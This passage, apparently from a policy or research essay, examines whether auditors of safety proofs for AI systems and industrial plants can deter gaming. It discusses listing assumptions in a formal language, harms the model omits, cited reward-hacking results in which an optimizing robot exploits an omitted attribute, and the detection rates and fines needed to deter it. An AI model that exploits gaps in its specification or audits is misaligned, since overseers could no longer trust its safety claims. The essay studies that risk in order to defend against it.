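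Gaming can be deterred even when the audit problem is hard to optimize. For example, an auditor with enough money to check all nine classes does not have to choose among them.

The auditor doesn't need to know in advance how much authors save by gaming each class. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that it can learn this by trying different rates, and that the average loss from its mistakes shrinks toward zero. But the guaranteed improvement is slow. Halving the average loss takes roughly eight times as many audits with one class, and about 500 times as many with seven. The auditor also learns only about classes already on the list.

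### Can anyone list every class?

Much of the argument therefore depends on whether an auditor can list every class. An auditor could force the list to be finite by accepting only world models written in a fixed formal language. For example, each model might have to be a diagram of named variables, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another and a table of probabilities for each variable. Software could then list every assumption the language can express, including each missing arrow, meaning that one variable has no direct effect on another. A diagram with ten variables has 45 pairs to examine, and one with 100 variables has 4,950, which a computer can work through.

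The choice of language would then limit what any model could describe. No model could include a power cut that lasts a minute if the diagram has one time step per hour, or a pump that runs at half speed if pumps can only be "working" or "failed". An author who helped to choose the language could game that choice, and even a neutral committee would have to leave something out.

A variable that nobody thought to include is a good test of such a language. Suppose nobody remembers the power supply in the earlier example of two cooling pumps. A power cut stops both pumps at once, which links their failures, and the language can describe that link without naming its cause. If the proof has to hold when shared causes account for up to 10% of failures, it covers power cuts, fires and a bad batch of bearings even if nobody thought of them, provided that together they stay within that limit.

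Suppose the plant's coolant kills fish when it leaks into a river, and neither the world model nor the safety specification includes the river. The auditor can vary every number and add every possible arrow between the model's variables without finding the problem, because the list of assumptions covers only what the model's language can express. The model may still be accurate about the pumps, and the proof may still be valid.

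The auditor could require every proof to leave a margin for risks the model omits. If the specification allows 10 disasters per million uses and the modeled risk is 4 per million, the margin is 6 per million. Somebody then has to show that this margin is large enough. For an ordinary chemical plant, the accident records of similar plants may help. A new kind of AI system has no such record, and testing directly for rare disasters could take thousands of years.

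An auditor may not need a complete list, though. The cleaning robot's owner could safely leave out the kitchen because it mattered no more than either of the other rooms, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's unlimited losses require an omitted attribute that can fall far enough. Both results depend on how much harm the omissions could do, so an auditor who could put a reliable upper limit on that harm would not have to name every omission. Whether anyone can find such a limit depends on the system and its surroundings, so a general theorem is unlikely to settle the question.

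The author also has to find the gap, and the theorems don't show that the author will. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot keeps going until its score is as high as possible, and Armstrong and Brigo assume that the trader finds the best possible trade. In the recommendation example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that total value rises at first and falls only later, so a system that stopped early would have done some good.

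However, an author can find a gap without understanding it. If a developer generates 50 plant designs and keeps the cheapest one that passes, it will tend to pick one that saves money on containing the coolant, even if nobody has thought about the river.

### What an escape would take

An audit regime is most likely to escape gaming in a small domain that people built themselves, as when an AI translates a program from one programming language into another. The auditor can specify the permitted inputs and require both programs to give the same output for each one. That leaves few assumptions to check, though attacks through the hardware remain possible.

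For a bank's risk model, an auditor can list most of the classes of assumptions but may not have the resources to check them all at the necessary rate. The European Central Bank's review came fairly close, but it took 200 on-site investigations. Larger penalties would allow fewer checks but would also fall on honest mistakes. The output floor needs no list of assumptions, but the bank can still game the standardized figure that sets it.

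Limiting the author's search is realistic for AI. The auditor's own AI can write the world model, as in the earlier proposal, and the auditor can make the developer wait before submitting another design. These limits don't help if the auditor's AI also leaves the river out of its world model.

A cheap honest alternative protects even against unknown classes, as in the pricing example. The hardest case is therefore an AI system so dangerous that the only honest alternative is to keep it off the market. Suppose the system is worth $1 billion to its developer and gaming the world model costs almost nothing. If a developer caught gaming is barred from selling the system and fined $1 billion, the auditor has to detect at least half of all gaming to deter it. With a $9 billion fine, detecting 10% would be enough. With no fine, detection would have to be nearly certain. If the developer can simply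 correct the model and apply again, even certain detection may not be enough.
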